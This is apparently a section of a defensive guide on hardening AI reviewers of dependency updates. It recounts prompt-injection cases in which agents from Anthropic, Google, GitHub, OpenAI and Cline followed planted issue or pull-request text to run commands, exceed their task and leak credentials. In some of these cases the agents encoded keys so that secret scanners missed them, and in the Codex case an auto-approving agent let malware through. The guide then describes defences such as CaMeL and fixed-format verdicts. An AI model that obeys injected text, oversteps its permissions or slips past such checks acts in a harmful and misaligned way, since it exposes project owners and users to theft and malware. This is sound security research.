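A team can make the rule hard to break by marking every update as incomplete when it arrives. The program changes that mark to "clear" only after receiving a valid verdict for every file in the exact version under review. A crash, an empty reply or a forgotten file then leaves the update on hold. Files identical to those in a version the team has fully reviewed don't need another complete reading, although new code elsewhere in the package may use them differently.

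Malformed replies need the same treatment as refusals. When Cloudflare added at least 1,000 comments to scripts, two of the more capable models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict in the required format. Cloudflare excluded malformed replies when it compared different amounts of comment text. That is reasonable for measuring judgement, but a working pipeline still has to handle each of those files.

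Retrying is sensible after a network fault, but unlimited retries help an attacker. Suppose a malicious file prevents a verdict 95 percent of the time and gets a false clearance the other 5 percent. If the program makes up to n attempts and stops at the first verdict, the chance of a false clearance is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance is 5 percent with one attempt and about 23 percent with five. One retry is usually enough for a temporary fault. After that, the file should go to a different kind of check, such as the static analysis, sandbox or human review that Cohen suggests. A file that shows no harmful behavior in a sandbox may still be malicious, since Tom's Hardware reports that the Hades malware can erase itself when it detects one.

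The time a team spends on held updates depends on how many the reviewer can't finish. In the full collection that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used, about 3 percent of the original files were too long for the single-prompt scanner. That is only a rough guide, because half of those files were malicious and an update usually contains many files. If a team received 200 updates a week and had to hold 3 percent of them, six would need attention, which would take two hours at 20 minutes each.

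Waiting those two hours is reasonable for most updates, but a delay can be dangerous when the update fixes a security problem. If the reviewer can't finish shortdate 2.4.2, holding it leaves the team with the malware in 2.4.1. People should therefore review security fixes first. These updates should not pass automatically, because an attacker can describe any update as a security fix. The team could also go back to shortdate 2.3 while it waits.

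The table lists what to do with each kind of unfinished review. In every case, the update stays on hold until another check has covered the missing part and someone has accepted the result.

| Result | Where the file goes next | What holding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An ordinary program searches it for planted text. It then goes to static analysis and a second model with a different filter or none. A person decides whether the refusal has an innocent cause. | A person's time for each update. Honest packages that contain sensitive material may need this with every release. |
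| Timeout | The program checks whether other reviews also timed out and retries once. If only this file fails again, it goes to preprocessing and then to a person. | Usually minutes or hours. During an outage at the model's provider, every update waits, including security fixes. |
| Malformed reply | The program retries once with the same input. If the second reply is also invalid, the file follows the route for a refusal. | One more model call, and a person's time if the retry fails. |
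| Partial coverage | Preprocessing shortens large files for another review. Anything still unread, including compiled code, goes to static analysis, a sandbox and a person. | Seconds or minutes of processing and usually a few cents per file. Human review takes longest here, because the unread code is often large or hard to read. |

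## Limiting the reviewer's tools, credentials and network access

A reviewing agent that follows injected text can leak secrets as well as give a wrong verdict, because it often has access to secrets and a way to send data out. The secrets may be only those the review needs, such as a key for calling the model and a token for reading the pull request. The agent can leak them in an ordinary comment, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

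In June 2026 Microsoft published guidance that includes the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an AI workflow that processes untrusted input may either have access to secrets or be able to change things and communicate with the outside, but never both. A package reviewer always processes untrusted input, so a team that wants it to post comments has to keep secrets away from it.

### Comment and Control

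On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed Comment and Control, an attack that worked on three AI agents that run in GitHub workflows. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review was the most like a package reviewer of the three. It checks pull requests for vulnerabilities and posts its findings as comments. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* had presented it as a way to catch vulnerabilities before they reach production.

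ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained instructions for Claude. Claude ran commands that listed the machine's running programs and their environment variables, and it included the output in its findings. The tool then posted the findings, including the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token, on the pull request. The same output appeared in the workflow's log, where few people would notice it.

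The design had three faults. The tool inserted the title directly into the operator's prompt. It started Claude without restricting its tools, which included a shell for running commands. The Claude process also inherited every environment variable in the workflow, including the credentials. Correcting either the second or third fault would have prevented this theft even if the model had followed instructions in the title.

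Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command used in the demonstration. Guan said in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that the method should still work in principle because the reviewer still had far more tools than it needed, but Guan had not tried a full attack on the corrected version.

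Two weeks later, Microsoft reported a related weakness in Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic tool for GitHub workflows. Anthropic had removed the credentials from the sandbox where the tool's shell ran, but the file-reading tool ran in the main process, which still held them. Injected text could make Claude read the key from a system file. In Microsoft's test, Claude also altered the key before printing it, so GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise it. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files on 5 May, six days after the report. Like the response to Guan, this fix blocked one way to reach the secrets without removing them from the process that held them.

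In the documentation for its *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, Anthropic warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before the workflow runs for outside contributors. According to Guan, Anthropic added security guidance to the documentation in response to the report, so early users may not have seen this warning.

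The recommended setting does less for dependency updates, because the team's own bot opens the pull request rather than an outside contributor. By default, GitHub also withholds secrets from pull requests made from someone else's copy of a repository, but this doesn't usually cover Renovate, which normally puts its changes in a branch of the team's own repository. An update from a trusted bot can therefore start a reviewer that has access to secrets, even though a stranger wrote the package. The pull request's title usually contains only the package's name and version, so an attacker would have to use the release notes or the package's files.

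### How Google's and GitHub's agents failed

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps projects handle issues (bug reports and requests posted on GitHub). Instructions in an issue's title and comments made the agent publish its own Gemini key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions, but SecurityWeek reports that the agent's tools stayed the same. Microsoft also recommends such warnings, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks and makes an agent more predictable.

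GitHub's Copilot agent had stronger protection. A filter removed sensitive environment variables from its shell, a scanner looked for secrets in its changes, and a firewall limited its network connections. The attack got past all three. The filter did not cover the other processes on the machine, and the shell could read their variables. The scanner looked for known token formats and missed an encoded copy of the credentials. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, so the agent could send them out in an ordinary commit.

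The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan supplied more evidence, it paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to restrict.

These were demonstrations, and Guan's account gives no success rates, but they show that filters fail in ways a designer can easily overlook. GitHub's layers were all meant to stop an agent from misusing credentials stored on its own machine. If the credentials had been elsewhere, none of the layers would have had to work perfectly.

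### The unauthorised Cline release

An incident in February 2026 involving Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installs, showed that an agent can endanger credentials that its own workflow doesn't hold. The agent sorted and answered new issues rather than reviewing packages, but like a reviewing agent, it read text from strangers and could run commands.

Cline's maintainers added the bot on 21 December 2025. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and that Claude, the model behind it, had shell access. The bot's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how an attacker could still use the bot to reach Cline's publishing credentials.

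An attacker could write an issue title that led Claude to install a package that ran the attacker's code. That code had access to the repository's cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later workflows run faster. It could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then save altered files under the same names. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded files from the same cache, so its next run would execute the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Those credentials also worked for full releases.

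Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users hadn't asked for.

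The release was available for about eight hours. The usual figure of 4,000 affected machines comes from a security vendor's blog post, grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Cline's account gives no number. The figure is plausible as a count of downloads. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, reports 418,545 downloads over the 30 days ending on 17 February, which averages about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package several times.

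The attacker probably obtained the token through the bot. Cline describes this route as the cause, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concluded that someone had found Khan's test before he published it and used the same method. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the theft happened. Khan saw signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February but could not tell whether the tampering had started with the bot.

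The harm was small because the attacker installed a harmless program. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that the same route could have led to a malicious version of Cline's editor extension, which updates automatically for many of its users. Teams that limit an agent's permissions therefore also need to check which shared files the agent can change and which other workflows use those files.

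### Reading the package without running it

A reviewer should read a package without installing it. An ordinary program can download the exact archive that the registry distributes and unpack it as plain files, without running install scripts, builds or tests. The model then receives the text of those files and cannot execute them.

Telling an agent to be careful about what it runs is much weaker protection than limiting its tools, credentials and network access. In a demonstration for AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to security-test an altered copy of geopy, a real Python library. They had added a malicious program, along with documentation that presented it as part of the library's own security checks. Both agents ran the program while in modes where a model, instead of a person, approves most commands.

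The documentation made a false claim about a file, and running that file seemed to fit the task. It gave the agents no obviously hostile order. The researchers developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supplied source code but ran it anyway.

The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully numerous times but give no success rate. Their request for "security testing" may have made the agents more likely to run code, and an agent asked only to read the code might have been more cautious. But the institute names automated review of dependency updates as exposed, and a team that gives the reviewer no way to run the package doesn't need to know how likely the reviewer is to run it.

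### Running code in a disposable sandbox

Reading a package without running it will miss some malware, particularly in compiled or heavily obfuscated files. A team that also wants to see what a package does when it runs should run it in a separate sandbox, away from the model and its credentials. The sandbox can record which files the package opens and which addresses it tries to contact, but this record is untrusted, like other command output.

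The team should delete the sandbox after each package and keep nothing from it that another job will rely on. Cline's bot already ran on a temporary machine, but the shared cache remained after the machine was deleted. Khan recommends that workflows with publishing credentials not use a cache at all, because the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. Cline has since made this change.

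Sandboxes can have flaws too. AI Now Institute cites two vulnerabilities reported in 2026 in Claude Code's sandbox, and argues that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox is well placed to look for a way out. Its demonstration did not include an escape, so it does not show how hard that would be. Teams still have good reason to keep anything valuable off the machine that hosts the sandbox.

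### Removing secrets and outgoing connections

An agent can use its model without being able to read the key the model requires. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that gives the agent no secrets in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents in repositories. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on a larger machine. It sends model requests to a proxy in another container, which adds the key and forwards them. A separate gateway holds the token for reading GitHub. If injected text makes the agent print all its environment variables, the output contains no keys.

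The remaining credentials should grant as little access as possible. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts when a key is used from an unfamiliar network address or its use suddenly increases. An attacker who steals a key that can only call a model may still run up the team's bill, but can't use the key to publish a release.

The agent's network access should be just as narrow. If another program has already downloaded shortdate 2.4.1 and its earlier versions, the reviewer needs to contact only the model proxy, not the web, the registry or GitHub. Copilot's firewall could not block the theft because Copilot's job included sending commits to GitHub. A reviewer that reads files from a folder doesn't need to send commits, so the team can block its access to GitHub.

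GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from an agent involves a trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the project's setup, so GitHub had to give them restricted access to parts of the host machine. A package reviewer that only reads needs far less of this, so the same restrictions should reduce its usefulness less.

### Allowing only named tools

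A team can block dangerous tools or allow only those the agent needs. Anthropic responded to Guan by blocking a single command, although other commands can reveal the same information. Guan recommends allowing only the tools, secrets and network addresses that are necessary. A package reviewer might have tools to list files, read a file inside the unpacked package and search the text. The program behind each tool has to enforce the limits, since a file reader that accepts any path can also read the machine's system files.

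Even a short list of allowed tools can include one that an attacker could misuse. For example, hackerbot-claw tried to use the tool for posting comments to post a false approval. A reviewer doesn't need that tool if another program can report the reviewer's result.

### Passing a fixed-format verdict to a separate job

That other program can hold the permissions the reviewer lacks. In GitHub's design, the agent can only request changes, and the system stores these requests until the agent finishes. Ordinary programs then check whether the workflow's author allowed each kind of change, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted content. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that separate jobs with their own permissions carry out the requests that pass.

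For a package review, the request can be even simpler than a comment. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a model that reads untrusted text can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain a sentence for another model to follow. In one example, a model reads a bug report and passes on a category for the bug, file numbers and line numbers. A second model uses them to find and fix the bug without seeing the report.

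A reviewer could describe the credential collection in shortdate in the same way:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Verdict | malicious, clear or incomplete |
| Reason | one of eight fixed categories, such as "sends credentials out" |
| File | a number from a list that an ordinary program made |
| First and last line | two numbers within that file |

The receiving job checks that every value is valid, matches it to the exact archive under review and posts a message from its own template. The message points the reader to the suspicious lines instead of including the model's description of them, so it can't contain a misleading summary or a command written by the model.

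A fixed format also limits how much data one reply can carry. If the fields have k₁, k₂, …, kₘ possible values, a reply can carry at most

log₂(k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ)

bits. With three verdicts, eight reasons, 40 files and up to 2,000 lines per file, that is about 32 bits. A random token of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so leaking one through this format would take at least eight replies. If the format allowed a list of eight findings, a single reply would be enough. Jacob and colleagues recommend keeping such lists short, though their concern is that a long list could carry a coded instruction. Free text has no comparable limit, and one sentence can hold an entire token.

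### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Some teams want an agent that can do more than return a verdict, such as find the owner of an affected project and send a warning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern proposed by Willison that makes this safer by using two models. The privileged model receives the operator's request and decides which actions to take, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable that the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents.

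CaMeL is a stricter version of this pattern. Before anything reads the package, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task. An interpreter runs that program and calls the quarantined model where the program needs an answer about untrusted text. It also records where each value came from, so the team can add rules such as never sending private data to an unauthorised recipient. For shortdate, a simplified program might be:

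```
files = unpack("shortdate", "2.4.1")
verdict = quarantined_model(files)
if verdict == "clear":
    label(pull_request, "reviewed")
else:
    hold(pull_request)
```

A sentence in the README may change the verdict, but it can't add a step to the program that looks for passwords or sends an email, even if the quarantined model follows every instruction it reads. This is because the interpreter runs only the steps in the program.

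The protection can fail when one agent passes free text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to the attacker. The same thing could happen if a team pasted a reviewer's explanation of shortdate into the instructions of an agent that manages pull requests.

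The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. They tested it on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
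| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's measured benefit is small for the strongest models because they already resisted nearly all the attacks. The researchers caution against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, since the test did not include attackers who adapt to the model. In a large earlier test, such attackers succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL is still useful because its protection against added actions doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is.

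This protection makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. This is partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results.

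Agents lose more performance under CaMeL when the next step is hard to predict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The adapted version kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, even though its programs covered many possible screens in advance.

Reviewing a package is much more predictable. The steps for shortdate are the same as for any other npm package, so the team's developers can write the program once and don't need a privileged model to plan each review. This should avoid most of the loss measured in these studies, although none of them tested package review. The loss would return if the team wanted an agent to decide how to investigate each package, for instance by choosing which websites to consult.

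### Steering an approved plan

An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which planned steps the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, a fake cookie notice leads the agent to click on an advertisement by triggering a step the plan included for real cookie notices.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 such attacks. Of these, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against the CaMeL version. The researchers then built COBRA, which fixes in advance the addresses and values that each branch of the plan may use. COBRA blocked every attack in their benchmark and kept 97 percent of the usefulness on tasks without an attack.

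For shortdate, a system like COBRA could ensure that a "clear" verdict adds a label to this pull request and can't change any other, but not that the verdict is right. According to the paper, checking a request against the plan doesn't establish whether the condition for taking a branch was true. In a package review, that condition is the verdict, which the model bases on material from the attacker. When permission for an action depends on something that only untrusted content can establish, COBRA prompts the user before it commits to a plan. The equivalent for a package is to have a person or an independent check confirm the result.

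### What text in shortdate could still change

Suppose the team adopts all these restrictions, but the text in shortdate 2.4.1 still fully controls the model's reply. The attacker can no longer obtain credentials, contact an outside server, post their own text or alter files that another workflow uses. But the model can still return "clear", which the receiving job will accept as a valid value. If the team automatically merges updates after a "clear" verdict, the malware goes straight into the project.

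The attacker could instead cause a delay by making the model return "incomplete", or let it report the package as malicious but make it cite the wrong lines. The receiving job can check that those lines exist, but not that they are the ones that collect credentials. A person who sees only harmless code there might dismiss the warning, so the team should start with the cited lines but read beyond them.

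If the same model session reviews several updates, injected text in shortdate could change the verdicts on unrelated packages reviewed after it. The program should start a new session for each package and keep no notes from earlier ones. Any stored verdicts it reuses should come from records that the model can't edit.

Because false verdicts remain possible, the AI Now Institute recommends against using any AI agent on untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security-critical decisions. The geopy demonstration supports the advice about running code. The advice about decisions goes further, because it would rule out even a reviewer that has no tools and sends its warnings to a person. A team that followed this advice would avoid the model's false clearances but lose its warnings, and few teams have people who would read shortdate's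 code instead.

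## Deciding what a verdict may set in motion

A false clearance of shortdate 2.4.1 does no harm until a person or program acts on it. The team decides who or what may act on a clearance, and no text in the package can change that decision. Under any policy, the team should hold the update if the agent reports malware, so the policies below differ only in what they allow after a verdict of "clear".

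### Four uses for a clean verdict

The reviewer can just advise a person, who decides whether to merge. If it wrongly clears an update, that person may still find the code that collects credentials by reading the update themselves. But if they merge because the reviewer found nothing, the result is the same as with automatic merging, only later.

The team can instead make the verdict one of several checks that every update must pass. If the AI reviewer wrongly clears shortdate 2.4.1, the update still has to pass the others. This works only if a "clear" can't cancel another check's warning, and if the team keeps the other checks as strict as they were before it added the AI reviewer.

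If a clean verdict triggers the merge, one false clearance puts the malware into the project without anyone looking at it. GitGuardian describes a project, generator-jhipster, whose update to the malicious axios version began 40 minutes after the release and was in the main code 16 minutes later. Its workflow merged Dependabot updates automatically unless they were to a new major version. Adding an AI reviewer to a workflow like that can only help, but a team that starts merging automatically because it has an AI reviewer takes on the risk of a false clearance. Most teams don't merge updates automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that separate auto-merge tools merged about 8 percent of Dependabot's pull requests.

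The last option is to let the AI reviewer replace an older check. If the reviewer then wrongly clears malware that the older check might have stopped, the malware gets in, and nobody learns what the older check would have reported. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends partly on how much each check misses, which a team can measure. But an attacker can keep rewording a README until the model clears the package, and rewording has no effect on a fixed rule that flags new install scripts. Replacing a fixed rule is therefore the riskiest of the four uses, even if the model performs better on past malware.

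Holding the merge isn't always enough, because a project's tests may run the new version while the pull request is open. GitGuardian saw this during the Trivy compromise, when bots proposed the malicious version of the scanner and the projects' workflows ran it to test the proposal. The review should finish before any test installs the update, or the tests should run without secrets.

### Adding a second AI reviewer

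A team worried about false clearances could require two models to clear each update. If each model misses a share p of malicious updates, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of malicious updates. If their errors are independent, both models will miss 1 percent of them. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, that share rises to 3.25 percent, which is still far lower than one model's miss rate but more than three times what a team might expect if it assumed independence.

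The 0.25 figure comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same claims. Both models in a pair got 13.3 percent of the false claims wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so if both reviewers are upgraded, they may share more of their remaining errors.

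Choosing a different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and models built specifically to make judgements score work against fixed criteria. The two kinds tended to make the same errors.

None of these studies used packages, and nobody in them was trying to fool both models at once. If both reviewers read shortdate's README, a malicious author can test wordings on two similar models and publish one that fools both. The reviewers' mistakes on such an update could be much more correlated than their ordinary mistakes.

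PromptArmor's *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware* demonstrated in 2026 that an agent and its reviewer can both fail to stop an attack. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to help sort a project's GitHub issues. An outside contributor had hidden a one-line instruction in an issue, inside a comment that GitHub doesn't display. Codex followed it and asked to run an npm install command outside its sandbox. The user had chosen "Approve-for-me", which sends such requests to a second agent, and that agent approved the command. The package's install script then ran with the user's full permissions.

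OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation suggests how both agents could fail together. The approving agent typically sees the user's messages and the first agent's updates and tool output, so text from a malicious issue can reach both agents.

PromptArmor does not call this a vulnerability, because the vendors openly offer the option as one that accepts some risk. It quotes OpenAI's statement that the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and Anthropic's that its own version "doesn't eliminate" risk. OpenAI also reports that its testers misled the approving agent, and it does not expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

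PromptArmor gives no success rate, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports success rates from a test Anthropic commissioned, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19 percent of the time when the model had full access and 5.8 percent with the approving agent. The second setting also keeps a sandbox, which may explain some of the drop. Attacks on three Claude models never succeeded with Anthropic's approval system, but they almost never succeeded without it either, so the test shows little about how much protection the system adds.

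Anthropic's approver also sees less than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approver receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files the agent read or the agent's explanations. Including those made the approver worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Without them, it still let through 17 percent of 52 real examples of such actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

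A package team can apply the same principle. One model could read the code, while ordinary programs give the other only a list of changes, such as new dependencies and the addresses the package contacts in a sandbox. The attacker still influences that list, but has much less room in it for text meant to persuade the model. Neither model should see the other's verdict, and either should be able to stop the update.

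Several reviewers can also fail because each relies on another. Andrew Nesbitt makes fun of this in a fictional incident report about a malicious package that passes seven AI checks. The first check approves it because hidden text in the README mentions a security team approval that never happened. Nesbitt gives the root cause as "Six assumed another had read the code; the seventh read it and apologised." A real pipeline can avoid the first six failures by having an ordinary program record which files each check examined, and by ignoring any approval mentioned in the package.

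### Waiting periods

A waiting period depends only on a version's publication date, so injected text can't affect it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* announced that Dependabot now waits at least three days before proposing an update that isn't a security fix. Malicious versions of chalk, debug and other popular npm packages were available for about two hours in September 2025, and GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known incidents that found a wait could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. Security companies' scanners examine the new version during the wait, so the method doesn't depend on other teams installing it first.

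Before a three-day wait for new releases became the default, Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had set a wait, most commonly seven days. Another repository got the setting's name wrong, so its intended four-day wait had no effect. Teams should check that the wait actually holds back a new release.

An organization should also set the delay on new releases in every package manager its developers might use, because a delay in Dependabot doesn't affect an agent or a person who installs a package directly. GitGuardian helped investigate a case in which an AI coding agent updated a project's lock file and installed the malicious LiteLLM release.

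GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by maintainers. Waiting also helps less with obscure packages, which may attract little scrutiny. The fake ESLint add-on with text aimed at AI scanners stayed on npm for more than 21 months.

The wait also delays good updates, including some security fixes. Dependabot exempts its security updates, but it opens those only after someone has published an advisory. A fix released before its advisory looks like any other new version, so it has to wait too. A package manager's own waiting period can also delay a known fix. Willison (2026) lists several package managers, including pnpm, Yarn and uv, that allow exemptions for particular packages.

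For most fixes, three days is short compared with the delays that already exist. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that the median delay in adopting security fixes for Java packages was 73.2 days where projects showed signs of using Dependabot's security updates, and 10.4 days where they had set up ordinary version updates. Projects that set up version updates may simply be better maintained, but they also hear about a fix as soon as it is released. A team that turned off ordinary updates for fear of malware could therefore delay fixes by far more than three days. But three days is too long if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, so the team needs a way to make exceptions.

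### Install scripts, code rules and sandboxes

When version 12 of npm skips an unapproved install script, it gives a warning and completes the rest of the installation (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). A stricter setting makes the installation fail instead, which suits build servers where nobody reads warnings. The new default also blocks a trick that the Miasma worm used, in which a small build file made npm run code even though the package declared no script.

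Some legitimate packages need their scripts. If npm skips the step that compiles the password library bcrypt, the application fails later, when it tries to load the missing part. npm's approval tool lists the command each script runs but not what the command does, such as whether it reads credentials. Gooding describes a proposal to add that information and to mark scripts that are new or have changed since the last approved version. Until npm does this, a team needs its own rule for changed scripts.

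An AI system should not be able to approve a package's scripts. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the list of approved scripts is in the project's package.json file. An agent that can edit the project could add a package to the list, so a person should have to approve any change to it. Otherwise, an attack like PromptArmor's could get around the new default with one extra step.

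Blocking install scripts does not stop malware in a package's ordinary code. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how, on 14 July 2026, attackers published five malicious versions of tools for documenting software interfaces. None declared an install script. The malware started when an application loaded the package, and it could then receive commands from the attackers.

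Rules that examine the code can catch some of these cases, but Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that they work only if someone has written one for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Writing rules that compare an update with the previous version takes less foresight. The malicious axios release added a dependency, and the AsyncAPI releases added heavily obfuscated code to existing source files. Someone who knew nothing about the malware could write a rule to hold an update for either change. Legitimate releases also add dependencies, so such a rule should trigger a closer review rather than reject the update outright.

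Another useful rule, recommended by GitGuardian, is to turn off updates that change the code but not the version number. Projects can protect themselves against moved version tags by pinning a GitHub Action to an exact commit. But during the Trivy compromise, GitGuardian found a few cases in which Renovate replaced the pinned commit with a malicious one under the same version number.

A sandbox can reveal behaviour that rules and models miss, but only if the malware runs there. Costa's *What 36 Malicious npm Packages Can Do to Your Infrastructure* describes packages that posed as add-ons for the publishing system Strapi. They checked the computer's name and stopped unless it was "prod-strapi" or contained "prod". A sandbox with any other name would have recorded nothing suspicious. The code wasn't obfuscated, though, and Costa worked out what it did by reading it. An AI reviewer would probably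 have been more useful than a sandbox here, but the reverse may be true for a heavily disguised file. A sandbox run that finds nothing is a poor reason to overrule a warning from the code review.

### What provenance proves

Provenance, the signed record of how a version was built, is most informative when it is missing. The attacker who stole only the npm login for shortdate can't produce a record that points to the real repository. If all earlier versions had one and 2.4.1 doesn't, a simple rule can hold the update.

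A valid record is much weaker evidence. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all with valid provenance. SLSA, the project that defines security levels for build systems, describes the attack in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). A badly configured workflow ran code from the attackers' pull request, and that code altered files in a shared cache. When TanStack's real release workflow later loaded those files, the code in them copied a temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

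The signed records correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a rule that checked both would have passed the malware. SLSA recommends build systems that keep jobs from affecting one another, and this isolation would have prevented the attack on the cache. SLSA also found that both workflow runs that published the malware had ended in failure, a warning sign outside the provenance.

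Better isolation would not have stopped the AsyncAPI attack. The attackers used the project's own bot account to add malicious code to the real repositories, and the normal release process built and signed it. The provenance record was accurate, but it couldn't show that the maintainers had wanted the change. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports another malicious release with valid provenance in August.

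The publishing system can also have flaws. npm's Trusted Publishing accepts releases from a named repository without a stored password. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the system identified the repository by name instead of by its permanent number until GitHub fixed this on 2 October. Teams should hold an update that has lost its provenance, but should never skip another check because an update's provenance is valid.

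### What a person can add

People may know things about an update that are not in the package, such as that the maintainer announced a rewrite or that their own application has no use for the new feature. They can also ask the maintainer about a strange release through another channel. A user reading a Dependabot update noticed the hidden instruction in jqwik.

Routine approval is much less reliable. Of the 95 malicious axios pull requests that bots opened and projects merged, 45 were apparently merged through people's accounts. GitGuardian observes that developers often approve such requests with little scrutiny because they are so familiar.

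Anthropic measured a similar problem with the permission prompts in Claude Code. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Testers caught just six commands that the automated check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6 percent.

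Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects. The study also tested quick decisions made during other work, not package reviews. It is still good evidence against asking people to approve every update, and it shows that replacing an older check can be an improvement when that check is a person clicking through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when the changes are high-stakes.

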